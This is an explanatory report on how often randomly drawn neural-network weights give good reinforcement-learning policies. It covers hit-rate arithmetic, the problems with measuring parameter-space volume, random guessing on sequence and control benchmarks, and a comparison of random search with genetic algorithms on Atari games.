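# How common good policies are in parameter space: evidence from random search, neuroevolution and weight-agnostic networks

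## What it means for good policies to be common

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called a reward. Normally someone must train the program before it does anything useful, by adjusting it slightly after each batch of experience, many thousands of times. A few well-known tasks don't require this. Researchers have given small neural networks random weights, left them untrained, and found that a fair number could balance a pole. Others have evolved networks by mutation and selection, looked for wirings that do a task with nearly any weights, or added noise to large language models and kept the copies that scored best.

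The claim that good solutions are plentiful among possible networks can refer to several quantities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude. We need to define these quantities before we can judge whether the results support the claim.

### Policies, weights and returns

A policy is the rule an agent uses to decide what to do; OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines it in much the same way. In this report, the rule is usually a neural network with fixed weights. In CartPole, a standard test task, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. At each step the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and pushes the cart left or right. The simplest network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to get a weighted sum. It does this once for each action, using eight weights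 in total, and takes the action with the larger sum. A bigger network first passes the four numbers through hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function such as tanh. With two hidden layers of four units each, the CartPole network has 40 weights.

A network's parameter space is the set of all possible settings of its weights. Each setting is a point whose coordinates are the weights in a fixed order, so a network with eight weights has an eight-dimensional parameter space. The architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, determines the number of dimensions.

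An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward a policy collects in it. CartPole gives one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The starting position varies at random, so the same weights earn different returns in different episodes. The natural measure of a policy with weights w is therefore its expected return J(w), the average over all the episodes it might face. Nobody can run all of them, so Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, ran each random network for 20 episodes and took the mean. Their CartPole plots show that one episode is too few, because some of the best single episodes came from networks with rather low averages that had started from a favourable position. Averaging reduces this problem, but when good policies are rare and slightly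 worse ones are common, some of the policies that appear good will be slightly worse ones that had lucky starts.

### The hit rate and its arithmetic

Suppose someone draws the weights w at random from a stated probability distribution D, the sampling distribution. The hit rate at threshold s is the probability that the resulting policy scores at least s:

p(s) = P[J(w) ≥ s], with w drawn from D.

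Oller and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task as the probability mass in weight space that belongs to acceptable solutions. Some other papers call this "solution density". The hit rate, or the share of sampled policies that reach a given score, can only fall as the required score rises, so a claim that good policies are common is incomplete without a score threshold. For CartPole the customary threshold is an average score of 195.

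Pure random search, the search procedure that goes with this definition, draws weight settings independently from one fixed distribution, scores each, and keeps the best. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) describe it as the simplest random search method and recommend it as a benchmark for other algorithms. When applied to network weights, it is also called random weight guessing. Because the draws are independent and the distribution never changes, its running time depends only on p.

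If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, then N draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected number of draws up to and including the first success is 1/p. Very small rates are easier to handle as logarithms, so the difficulty of a success can be measured in bits as −log₂ p. A ten-bit target is as hard to hit as correctly calling ten tosses of a fair coin in a row. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their bits add. If success requires two independent events, one of four bits and the other of six, its difficulty is ten bits.

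Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that someone who guesses until a network fits the data tries about 1/p candidates, and so in effect chooses from a list of that length. In learning theory, how much data a learner needs depends on the logarithm of the list's length, which here is about −log p. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same quantity to measure how much information a trained network contains.

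Oller and colleagues found that p is roughly 3% for CartPole with the simplest network. At p = 3%, the probability of at least one success in ten draws is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. This probability passes 50% at 23 draws and 95% at 99, and the expected wait is 33 draws. A 3% chance corresponds to 5.06 bits, slightly more than guessing five coin tosses correctly. Solving a task like this after a few hundred episodes of training is weak evidence for a method, since random guessing would solve it too.

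If N draws produce no successes, the hit rate may still be above zero, but it cannot plausibly be large. The largest hit rate p that leaves a 5% chance of no successes satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/N at 95% confidence. Drug-safety analysts call this the rule of 3, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that a trial did not observe. Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 networks per architecture. If a sample of that size contained no successes, the hit rate would be below 0.03%, or equivalently −log₂ p would be above 11.7 bits. The sample would set no upper limit on the number of bits, which could be 12 or 12 million. Showing by random sampling alone that a hit rate is below one in a billion takes three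 billion draws without a success.

### Why "volume" needs a measure

Saying that good policies fill some fraction of parameter space requires a way to measure that fraction, and geometric volume alone cannot provide one. Weights can be any real numbers, so the space is unbounded and can be divided into infinitely many cubes with sides of length one. If every cube had the same probability, the total would be either zero or infinite, never one. There is therefore no uniform distribution over the whole space, and a claim that 3% of it is good depends on which distribution is chosen.

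Comparing raw volumes does not help either, because the region of low-error settings can have infinite volume. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights that lead into such a layer by a positive number α, and dividing all those that lead out by α, does not change what the network computes. Suppose a low-error setting is surrounded by a small ball of nearly equivalent settings. Rescaling turns this ball into a new region where every point works as well as before, and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights leading in and out. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume as large as one likes. If they are equal, different values of α give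 endless separate regions of the same volume, so their total volume is infinite.

Their theorem concerns the errors of trained networks, but the argument also applies to returns, and to bad policies as well as good ones. The ratio of two infinite volumes is undefined, so it can't give the share of policies that are good. Scherlis and Belrose ran into a simpler version of this problem with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without effect. They solved this by measuring regions with the distribution used to initialise the network before training. The whole parameter space then has a measure of one, so every region has a finite share.

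The fraction of policies that are good can depend on how the parameters are defined and sampled. Suppose a policy has a single positive weight w and works when w is between 1 and 2. If w is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the policy works 10% of the time. Another programmer writes the same controller in terms of v = w² and draws v uniformly between 0 and 100. The possible policies and the good ones are the same as before, but v must now fall between 1 and 4, which happens 3% of the time.

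The effect of the choice of weight distribution varies in practice. Oller and colleagues tried uniform and Gaussian distributions on five classic control tasks and got nearly the same results, though they warn that the range of the weights may be critical for other tasks and larger networks. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) reports equally stable score distributions for robot-arm tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Part of this stability can be explained using the eight-weight CartPole network, where multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies both output sums by ten. The larger sum stays larger, so the overall scale of the distribution has no effect. Scale can matter in networks with hidden tanh units, because these units are almost linear when the weights are small and behave almost like switches when the weights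 are large.

*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) proposes using randomly drawn policies to predict how easy a task is to learn. Its measure estimates how much a policy's weights determine its return. For a simulated two-legged walker, Furuta and colleagues computed this measure for seven architectures and compared it with the scores after ordinary training. The correlation was 0.78 with standard normal weights, but −0.97 with weights from a common initialisation that narrows its range as layers get wider. Seven architectures is a small sample, and changing the distribution also changed where training started, so the reversal could have more than one cause. Furuta and colleagues name dependence on the sampling distribution as the biggest limitation of their measures.

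Architecture also affects how common good policies are. A bias is an extra weight that adds a constant to a unit's input. A network with biases can represent every policy that the same network without them can, since the biases can be set to zero, but adding them changes how likely a random network is to produce each policy. In the experiments of Oller and colleagues, random networks with biases mostly did worse. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, one in a thousand random networks without biases (two hidden layers of four units) averaged about −149 or better. With biases, at least 999 in a thousand stayed at the minimum score of −200.

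*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many ways in which different weights can compute the same function. In a tanh network, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the output unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units together with their weights. For one layer of four units, this gives 2⁴ × 4! = 384 versions of nearly every network. Good and bad policies both have these duplicates, and all versions of a network are equally likely under a standard normal distribution, so duplication does not by itself change the hit rate. It does mean that a distribution over weights differs from the distribution over policies that it induces, which is called the prior over policies.

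Restricting the weights avoids the problem of infinite volumes. Pakman and colleagues let each of N weights be either +1 or −1, which leaves 2^N settings that can in principle be counted. They still doubt that volume explains much. They study image classifiers, and they consider the idea that networks which do well on new images occupy more of weight space either tautological or ill-defined. Being ill-defined is less of a problem for control tasks, where the return defines success directly, but the explanation is still tautological. Saying that guessing worked because good policies occupy much of the space only restates the hit rate, and doesn't explain why the architecture and the distribution favour those policies.

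### Pure and adaptive random search

Many successful methods use random numbers but are not pure random search. An adaptive random search tries random changes around a current point and uses their scores to choose the next point to sample around. Evolution strategies do this by averaging the random changes, weighted by score, and genetic algorithms do it by repeatedly mutating the best members of a population. Oller and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes publish adaptive methods under the name "random search". They propose "randomized search" instead, arguing that these methods learn step by step and are more similar to gradient descent than to guessing.

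A toy example shows that adaptive search can be easy or hard even when good policies are equally rare. Suppose a policy has 20 weights, each +1 or −1, with exactly one correct setting, and the return is the number of correct weights. Pure random search hits the correct setting with probability 2^−20, so it needs about a million draws on average. An adaptive search that flips one randomly chosen weight at a time, and keeps the change only if the return goes up, needs about 58 flips on average from a random start. Now suppose the policy earns 20 for the correct setting and nothing for any other. A random draw still has probability 2^−20 of earning 20, but getting more weights right no longer raises the return until all 20 are right, so the adaptive search usually stays where it started.

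So we can infer little about the hit rate from the success of an adaptive method. Its success shows that the scores along the way gave usable directions for the search, which is evidence about how the return varies across parameter space, not about how much of the space contains good policies.

### Four different claims

The weakest claim is that a good policy exists somewhere in the parameter space. A single success by any method, including ordinary training, establishes this, and no number of failed guesses can refute it. In the toy example, the correct setting exists by construction but is as rare as possible.

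A much stronger claim is that good policies are common under the initial distribution. Testing it requires knowing the hit rate, p. Pure random search measures p directly, provided the architecture, distribution, threshold and number of draws are all recorded. When p is too small to measure by random guessing, it can be estimated indirectly, as Scherlis and Belrose do. Researchers find weight-agnostic networks by searching for wirings that perform the task with one shared weight over a range of values. A high success rate for these networks therefore applies only to the selected wiring and a distribution over a single number, not to typical wirings or independent weights.

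Good policies may also be common near a particular point and rare everywhere else. In the toy example, if 19 of the 20 weights are already right, flipping one weight at random succeeds one time in 20, compared with one in a million for drawing all the weights at random. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure a similar local hit rate around pretrained language models. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and record how often the score rises by at least a chosen margin m. The hit rate depends on both the noise size and the margin, and because the margin is measured from the unperturbed model's score, a better model has to reach a higher score to count as a hit. The same method makes almost no progress on models without pretraining. A high local rate therefore describes the region around the weights that pretraining reached through a very long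 search.

Lastly, a given search procedure may be able to reach good policies from its starting point within a given budget. Experiments with genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and gradient descent provide evidence about this, and the results can depend a lot on the starting point. In a small artificial task with three weights, Furuta and colleagues ran an evolution strategy from several starting distributions. The run centred on 0 solved the task faster than those centred on −3, −4 or −5, although the task, network and parameter space were the same. A high hit rate p guarantees that good policies are reachable, because random guessing will then succeed in about 1/p draws. But good policies can also be reachable when the hit rate is low, as the 58 flips show.

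## Guessing the weights of small controllers

Researchers first guessed network weights to check whether published benchmarks were too easy. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996) wrote a short note, *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, which Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) expanded into *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, published as a book chapter in 2001. In their tasks, a network received a long sequence, one element at a time, and then had to assign it to one of two classes. There were no actions or rewards. A task's hit rate is the probability that random weights classify every training sequence correctly.

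### Sequence tasks that fell to guessing

The networks were recurrent. Their units' outputs fed back into the network at the next step, which let it store information from early in the sequence. Training them by gradient descent was hard, because the error signal tends to shrink as the algorithm traces it back through many steps. Several groups had proposed remedies and compared them on the same few tasks. In the latch task, the network has to store one bit through hundreds of steps of noise. In the two-sequence task, the first element or the first three determine the class. In the parity task, the class depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The Tomita grammars are simple rules that a string of symbols either obeys or breaks.

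Schmidhuber and colleagues drew every weight from between −100 and 100 and tried the network on 100 sequences of 500 to 600 elements. If it got any wrong, they drew all the weights again. Networks that got all 100 right then classified at least 99% of 100 new sequences correctly. The table gives the average number of guesses for the best architecture they tried, next to the earlier results they cite.

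| Task | Average guesses | Best earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, three free parameters | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Two-sequence, one element determines the class | 718 | none cited |
| Two-sequence, three elements determine the class | 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Parity | 250 | 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | about the same as without noise |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 182 | 23,000 to 46,000 sequences |
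| Tomita grammar 2 | 1,511 | 77,000 to 200,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 4 | 13,833 | 46,000 to 210,000 sequences |

If each guess succeeds with probability p, the average wait is 1/p guesses. The 250 guesses for parity therefore correspond to a hit rate of about 0.4%, and the 68,000 for the harder two-sequence task to about 0.0015%.

The comparison with earlier methods is loose. The grammar results count training sequences, whereas a single guess can use up to 100 sequences, although a bad guess can fail on the first. The earlier grammar experiments also trained on strings of at most ten symbols, and Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that gradient descent does reasonably well on strings that short. In one case, the comparison in the 1996 note unfairly favored guessing. The note tested guessing on the two-sequence task with one informative element, but compared the result with other researchers'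 results for three. With three elements, guessing needed over 20 times as many trials as the best of the other methods.

The latch task shows why guessing can be so quick. Getting the signs of the three parameters right is almost enough to solve it, and three signs have only eight combinations, so we'd expect to find a solution about every eight guesses. The measured average was six. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain the other successes similarly, arguing that the exact values of the weights hardly matter, so large regions of weight space consist almost entirely of solutions.

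They blamed the benchmarks for this. If random weights solve a task after a few hundred tries, success on that task is poor evidence that a new algorithm can handle long delays. They did not recommend guessing as a training method and expected it to be infeasible for realistic tasks, which need many input weights or very precise ones. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) used guessing to rule out easy problems for testing their own recurrent network. They showed that guessing beat earlier algorithms on the problems used to promote those algorithms, then tested their network on a problem that random search could not solve quickly.

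Pole balancing shows how fast the hit rate of random guessing can fall as a control task gets harder. When one pole must stay up for 100,000 steps, guessing takes 199 attempts on average if the network receives the position and speed of both the cart and the pole. Without the speeds, it takes 8,557. With two poles of different lengths on the same cart, it takes 474,329, even when the network receives every position and speed. The best adaptive methods take 98 attempts on the first of these tasks and 895 on the last. Between those two tasks, the hit rate of guessing falls by a factor of more than 2,000, while the number of attempts adaptive search needs rises only about ninefold.

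### Five control tasks

Oller and colleagues made the most systematic measurements for control, using five classic tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, MountainCarContinuous, Pendulum and Acrobot. In MountainCar, the policy pushes the car left, pushes it right or does nothing, and loses a point for every step until the car gets out of the valley. In MountainCarContinuous, the policy also chooses how hard to push, and gets 100 points for getting the car out, minus a penalty for the force used. In Pendulum, it must swing a pendulum up and hold it there, with penalties for angle, speed and effort. In Acrobot, it must swing the tip of a two-link arm above a certain height, and loses a point for every step.

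For each task, Oller and colleagues tried networks with no hidden layer (linear), one hidden layer of four units, and two such layers, which had between 2 and 52 weights without biases. They generated 10,000 networks of each kind by drawing the weights from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the best average score over 20 episodes and, in brackets, the 99.9th percentile, the score that one network in a thousand reached. The "solved" thresholds come from public leaderboards.

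| Task | "Solved" | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 (200) | 200 (200) | 200 (200) |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 (−144.2) | −137.7 (−147.6) | −123.3 (−149.2) |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0 (0) | 44.0 (4.1) | 96.1 (73.5) |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 (−80.5) | −77.3 (−80.2) | −76.0 (−81.4) |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 (−916.7) | −870.4 (−932.5) | −635.3 (−939.5) |

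CartPole is the only easy task. Just over 3% of the 10,000 linear networks solved it, and testing them all took 190 seconds on a 32-core machine, or about 0.6 seconds per solution. On MountainCarContinuous, between one and about ten of the networks with two hidden layers passed the threshold, an observed rate of 0.01% to 0.1%. No network solved MountainCar, Acrobot or Pendulum. By the rule of 3, the hit rate for each architecture on these tasks is probably below 0.03%. This limit is the same for Acrobot and Pendulum, even though the best guess missed the threshold by about 15 points on Acrobot and almost 500 on Pendulum.

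These results depend on thresholds that are only conventions. Furuta and colleagues trained agents on the same five tasks, using 23 combinations of standard algorithms and settings per task. None reached −60 on Acrobot either; the best averaged −64.8. The best of the eight combinations that used the deep Q-network algorithm averaged −170, much worse than the roughly −80 that one random network in a thousand achieves. On MountainCarContinuous, 16 of the 23 combinations scored zero, and the only one to pass 90 averaged 95.9, slightly below the best random network.

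The best random score is the highest of 10,000 noisy averages, so it probably benefited from lucky starting positions, while each trained score is an average over five runs. Finding the best random policy also took 200,000 episodes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that guessing competes with training, but it does show that the gap between trained policies and random ones that miss a threshold varies by task. A random Acrobot policy that counts as a failure may be about as good as many trained ones. On Pendulum, the best trained agents reached about −129, so random networks are far from good there.

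The linear network probably got zero on MountainCarContinuous more because its weights were too small than because it had no hidden layers. A good policy for this task pushes hard in whichever direction the car is already moving. But the speed never exceeds 0.07 in the simulator's units, so a speed weight of one adds at most about 7% of full force. In ordinary MountainCar, where only the order of the outputs matters and not their size, a linear network scored −120. Hidden layers can amplify a weak signal, because each layer multiplies it by further weights. If this explanation is right, drawing the linear network's two weights from a much wider distribution would find solutions.

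### Why biases hurt

Biases affected scores more than depth did. With two hidden layers, adding biases cut the 99.9th-percentile score on MountainCarContinuous from 73.5 to zero. For linear networks on Pendulum, the same percentile fell from −917 to −1,053. There were exceptions, such as Acrobot, where biases slightly improved the best score for all three architectures. Oller and colleagues did not explain why biases usually lowered scores.

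Small inputs are a likely reason that random biases hurt in the MountainCar tasks. The car starts at about −0.5 and its speed is always tiny, so a random bias of around one can outweigh both measurements. The network then pushes the same way nearly all the time, which does not rock the car out of the valley.

Symmetry may also matter in CartPole. Reversing the sign of every input to a tanh network without biases reverses the sign of every output. A network that pushes right in one state therefore pushes left in the mirror image of that state, as a good CartPole policy should. Random biases break this symmetry, so many networks favour one side.

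Even the worst of these networks differs from a policy that picks actions at random. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) analyses this difference with a simplified model of very wide networks. With fixed random weights, similar observations lead to similar actions, so the agent tends to keep going the same way. If new weights are drawn at every step, the agent wanders like a diffusing particle. Tasks like MountainCar need a long run of coordinated pushes, which a fixed random network is much more likely to produce by chance than a policy that picks each action at random.

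### What the spread of scores shows

Oller and colleagues argue that the whole distribution of scores is more informative than the hit rate alone. They sort the networks by average score and plot them as a curve. For CartPole the curve rises smoothly, with fewer networks at each higher score until the number spikes between 195 and 200. The spike is at least partly due to the 200-step limit, because networks that could balance the pole for 300 steps or 30,000 get the same score. For MountainCar most of the curve is flat at −200, the minimum score, because most networks never get the car out of the valley.

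They also plot how much each network's score varies between episodes. The worst networks fail every time and the best succeed every time, so their scores vary little. Networks in between succeed from some starting positions and fail from others, so their scores vary more. An algorithm that learns by comparing slightly different policies has to work with these noisy scores for much of its training.

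Oller and colleagues take a smooth curve as a sign that step-by-step learning should work, and a jump or a plateau as a sign that an algorithm needs to explore more widely. A plateau shows that most random starting points give a learner no information about how to improve. The inference from a smooth curve is weaker, because the curve doesn't show where in parameter space each score occurs. If we shuffled the scores at random among all the weight settings, the histogram, the curve and the hit rate would stay the same. But a small change to a good policy would no longer tend to give another good policy, so step-by-step learning would fail. Oller and colleagues leave open how well their analysis predicts how learning algorithms perform.

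### Predicting how well trained agents do

Furuta and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 13 tasks, including simulated robots that walk, hop and run. Their policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between a policy's weights θ and its return R:

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | θ)].

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term is the entropy of the returns from all the random policies together, and the second is the average entropy of the returns from a single policy. Suppose two policies are equally likely, and one always scores 0 while the other always scores 10. The return is as uncertain as a coin toss until we know the policy, and then it is certain, so PIC is one bit. If both policies score 0 or 10 at random, PIC is zero.

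PIC does not depend on whether high or low returns are unusual. Furuta and colleagues therefore also define policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was "optimal". An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest return and η controls how quickly the probability falls as r drops below r_max. They choose the η that makes POIC largest.

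To estimate both measures, they used 56 combinations of network and weight distribution, drew 1,000 networks from each, and ran every network for 1,000 episodes. They then compared the results with the average normalised scores of agents trained by various algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the trained scores, and 0.78 without the three tasks where POIC was highest. PIC had a correlation of −0.30. The average score of the random policies had a correlation of only 0.14, so it is almost no help in predicting trained scores. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, random policies averaged 0.7% of the way from the worst score to the best, while trained agents averaged 62%.

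PIC's poor results may be partly due to how it is estimated. Furuta and colleagues sort returns into 100,000 bins but run only 1,000 episodes per network. This limits the estimated entropy for each network to ln 1,000, or 6.91, even if the true value is much higher. On Pendulum, the estimate for a single policy averaged 6.81, close to this limit. Because PIC subtracts this entropy, underestimating it makes PIC too high, mostly in tasks where returns vary continuously. POIC does not use the bins.

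POIC has failed on other tasks, though. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* tested both measures on robot arms that reach for a target, where the order of difficulty is known in advance. With rewards for getting closer, PIC ranked an arm with two links as easier than an arm with one. POIC ranked the two-link task as easier with a reward only for reaching the target than with graded rewards, although a standard learning algorithm mastered the graded version and failed on the other without extra help. The distributions of random scores reflected difficulty better than either measure, as they were narrower for the two-link arm and narrower still without graded rewards.

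The arm experiments also extend random sampling to networks with more than 1,000 weights. None of the 10,000 random policies for each one-link arm with graded rewards had an average score close to the maximum. Some single episodes came close, probably because the arm happened to start near its target. Random policies for the two-link arm without graded rewards failed from every starting position.

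### Why the number of weights does not settle the matter

At least one in a thousand of the 40-weight CartPole networks got a perfect score. A common objection to guessing is that parameter space is too big. If each of 40 weights had only a 50% chance of being acceptable, a random draw would succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This calculation wrongly assumes that every weight has a requirement of its own.

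The linear CartPole network shows how few requirements a good policy can have. It has four weights for each action, but only the differences between the two sets matter, so four numbers describe the policy. Their overall scale has no effect, so the policy depends only on their direction in four-dimensional space. Standard normal weights make every direction equally likely, so the 3% hit rate means that 3% of directions work. For comparison, four random numbers all have the right signs about 6% of the time.

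Larger networks can be easier to guess. In the parity task, a recurrent network with one hidden unit and fewer than ten weights took 2,906 guesses on average, and a network with ten hidden units and about 50 weights took 2,797. Waiting times for rare events vary so much that an average over ten runs is typically off by about a third, so these two results are effectively the same. Removing each hidden unit's connection to itself from the larger network left about 40 weights and cut the average to 250 guesses, a difference much too large to be chance. In MountainCar, the 99.9th percentile score was −144 for linear networks with six weights, −149 for networks with 36 weights, and −200 for linear networks with biases, which have nine weights.

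The hit rate p depends on how many separate conditions the weights must meet and how precisely they must meet them. If success requires k independent conditions and each holds with probability q, then p = q^k, no matter how many other weights the network has.

Extra weights make guessing hopeless when each one adds a condition that the guess must meet. Suppose we add ten irrelevant inputs to a controller, and it works only if the weight on each of them is between −0.1 and 0.1. A weight drawn from a standard normal distribution falls in this range about 8% of the time, so the ten extra weights divide the chance of guessing a working controller by roughly 100 billion. Schmidhuber and colleagues give a similar example, a task in which the network must remember one event among many and each possible event has its own input. Oller and colleagues note that guessing seems, at first glance, unsuited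 to Atari games, where the input is an image and the networks are much larger.

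## Random networks and genetic algorithms on Atari

Atari 2600 games became a standard test of reinforcement learning after Mnih and colleagues trained a network called DQN in 2013 to play several of them from pixels alone (*Learning to Play*, 2026). *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a genetic algorithm (GA) could train networks of the same size, and used networks with random weights as a control. The best random networks beat DQN on three of the 13 games.

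### The genetic algorithm

The network takes four recent screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the images, applying the same weights to every part. These layers are followed by a layer of 512 hidden units and then one output for each joystick action. The network has over four million weights, about 100,000 times as many as the 40-weight CartPole network.

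The algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw 1,000 networks from a common initialisation. Biases start at zero, and every other weight comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit.
2. Let each network play one episode of at most 20,000 frames, and record its score.
3. Keep the 20 highest scorers as parents (truncation selection).
4. Make 1,000 children. For each one, pick a parent at random, copy it, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every weight.
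5. Let the ten best networks play 30 more episodes each, and carry the one with the highest average into the next generation unchanged (elitism).
6. Repeat from step 2 until the episodes have used up one billion frames.

Many GAs also mix the weights of two parents (crossover), but Such and colleagues left this out to keep the method simple. The algorithm uses the scores only to select which networks reproduce, and doesn't estimate which direction the weights should move.

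Such and colleagues chose settings like the mutation size by trying 36 combinations on six of the games. In *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution*, Clune, Stanley and Such (2018) explain that faster code had made this wider search practical, and that the search raised the GA's scores on most games above those they first published.

### Random search as a control

In a few games, the GA beat DQN's final score with its first generation of 1,000 random networks. Such and colleagues therefore asked whether the GA was doing more than random search. They drew networks from the same initialisation, used about as many frames as the GA, and reported the best network.

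The table compares both methods with evolution strategies (ES) and two other learning algorithms, DQN and A3C. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action. A3C makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. DQN trained on 200 million frames and the others on one billion each.

| Game | DQN | ES | A3C | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 112 | 264 | 143 | 263 |
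| Assault | 4,280 | 1,674 | 5,475 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 1,440 | 22,140 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 1,562 | 4,475 | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 1,267,410 | 911,091 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | 729 | 95 | −82 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 370 | 191 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 805 | 304 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 11,200 | 94 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 1,390 | 2,355 | 503 | 798 |
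| Skiing | −13,062 | −15,443 | −10,911 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 760 | 23 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 6,380 | 24,622 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

Random search beat DQN on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. It beat ES on Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing, and A3C on six games. It did badly elsewhere, scoring less than a tenth as much as DQN on Seaquest, about a twentieth as much as DQN on Enduro, and about 2% as much as ES on Atlantis.

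The GA scored higher than random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Selection and mutation therefore improved on random search alone. With six billion frames, the GA improved further on every game, reaching 6,220 in Frostbite and 11,254 in Kangaroo.

### The Frostbite policy

In Frostbite, the player jumps between four rows of icebergs that drift in different directions. The jumps gradually build an igloo, and entering the finished igloo earns a large bonus. Enemies roam the ice, and the player can collect food for extra points.

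One of the random networks played this game surprisingly well. It jumped down the four rows and back up three times, avoided the enemies, finished the igloo and entered it immediately. It then did the same on the next, harder level, collecting food along the way. Random search found this network in less than an hour, and it scored 3,620. DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

A single high score could be luck, so Such and colleagues tested the network on 200 new episodes. Each began with the player doing nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. The median score was 3,170, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,580 to 3,170.

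If the network always takes the action it rates highest, these 200 episodes include at most 31 different games. Each episode starts after a wait of 0 to 30 steps, which gives 31 possible starts, and the game has no randomness, so each start leads to exactly one game. Repeated scores would also explain why the upper end of the confidence interval equals the median.

This network was much better than a typical result of random search. The table's figure of 1,164 is the median of five runs' best scores, and each run tried a large number of networks.

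### How rare such policies are

Such and colleagues don't say how many networks random search tried, but we can estimate it from the number of frames. The GA used six billion frames over 348 to 1,834 generations, depending on the game and the run. Random search used one billion, enough for about a sixth as many generations. At 1,000 networks per generation, that is roughly 58,000 to 306,000 networks per run. For Frostbite, where the GA's median was 1,016 generations, the estimate is about 170,000.

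The estimate is most reliable for Enduro, where every run took exactly 348 generations, suggesting that all episodes lasted equally long. In Frostbite, random networks probably lose their lives sooner than evolved ones, so random search may have tried several times more than 170,000 networks. Good networks would then be rarer than estimated below.

If half of all runs of N networks include one that scores at least s, then (1 − p)^N = 0.5, where p is the probability that a single network scores that high. This makes p about 0.69/N. For a score of 1,164 and N = 170,000, p is about 1 in 240,000.

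The GA's first generation lets us estimate how common networks with lower scores are. In the median run, the best of the first 1,000 networks beat A3C's 191 points, but the GA needed three generations to beat DQN's 797. The next table combines these estimates. Most of them come from only five runs, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Frostbite score | Estimated share of random networks that reach it |
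|---|---|
| 191 (A3C) | at least 1 in 1,400 |
| 797 (DQN) | between 1 in 240,000 and 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,164 (median random-search run) | about 1 in 240,000 |
| 3,170 (the best-known random policy) | between 1 in 850,000 and 1 in 400,000 |

The last row assumes that the 3,170-point network came from one of the five runs, which together tried about 850,000 networks. In at least three of these runs, the final best network scored 1,164 or less. A network with a median score of 3,170 must average at least 1,585, because half its episodes score 3,170 or more and none scores below zero. So at most two runs can have ended with such a network.

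One or two successes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A single success in 850,000 draws is compatible with any rate between about one in 150,000 and one in 34 million. Such and colleagues also picked out this network because it was remarkable, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Taken at face value, the rate corresponds to 19 or 20 bits, compared with five bits for solving CartPole with a linear network. The GA needed far fewer attempts than this to do well, passing DQN's score after about 3,000 networks. This shows that mutating a mediocre Frostbite policy is a much better way to find a good one than drawing a new one at random.

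### Networks as lists of seeds

Such and colleagues stored each evolved network as a list of the random seeds used to create its first ancestor and every mutation since. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same noise from the same seed, so this list was enough to rebuild the network. Each seed takes 28 bits, so a network that would normally fill about 16 megabytes shrinks to a few thousand bytes. This method can compress only networks that evolved this way.

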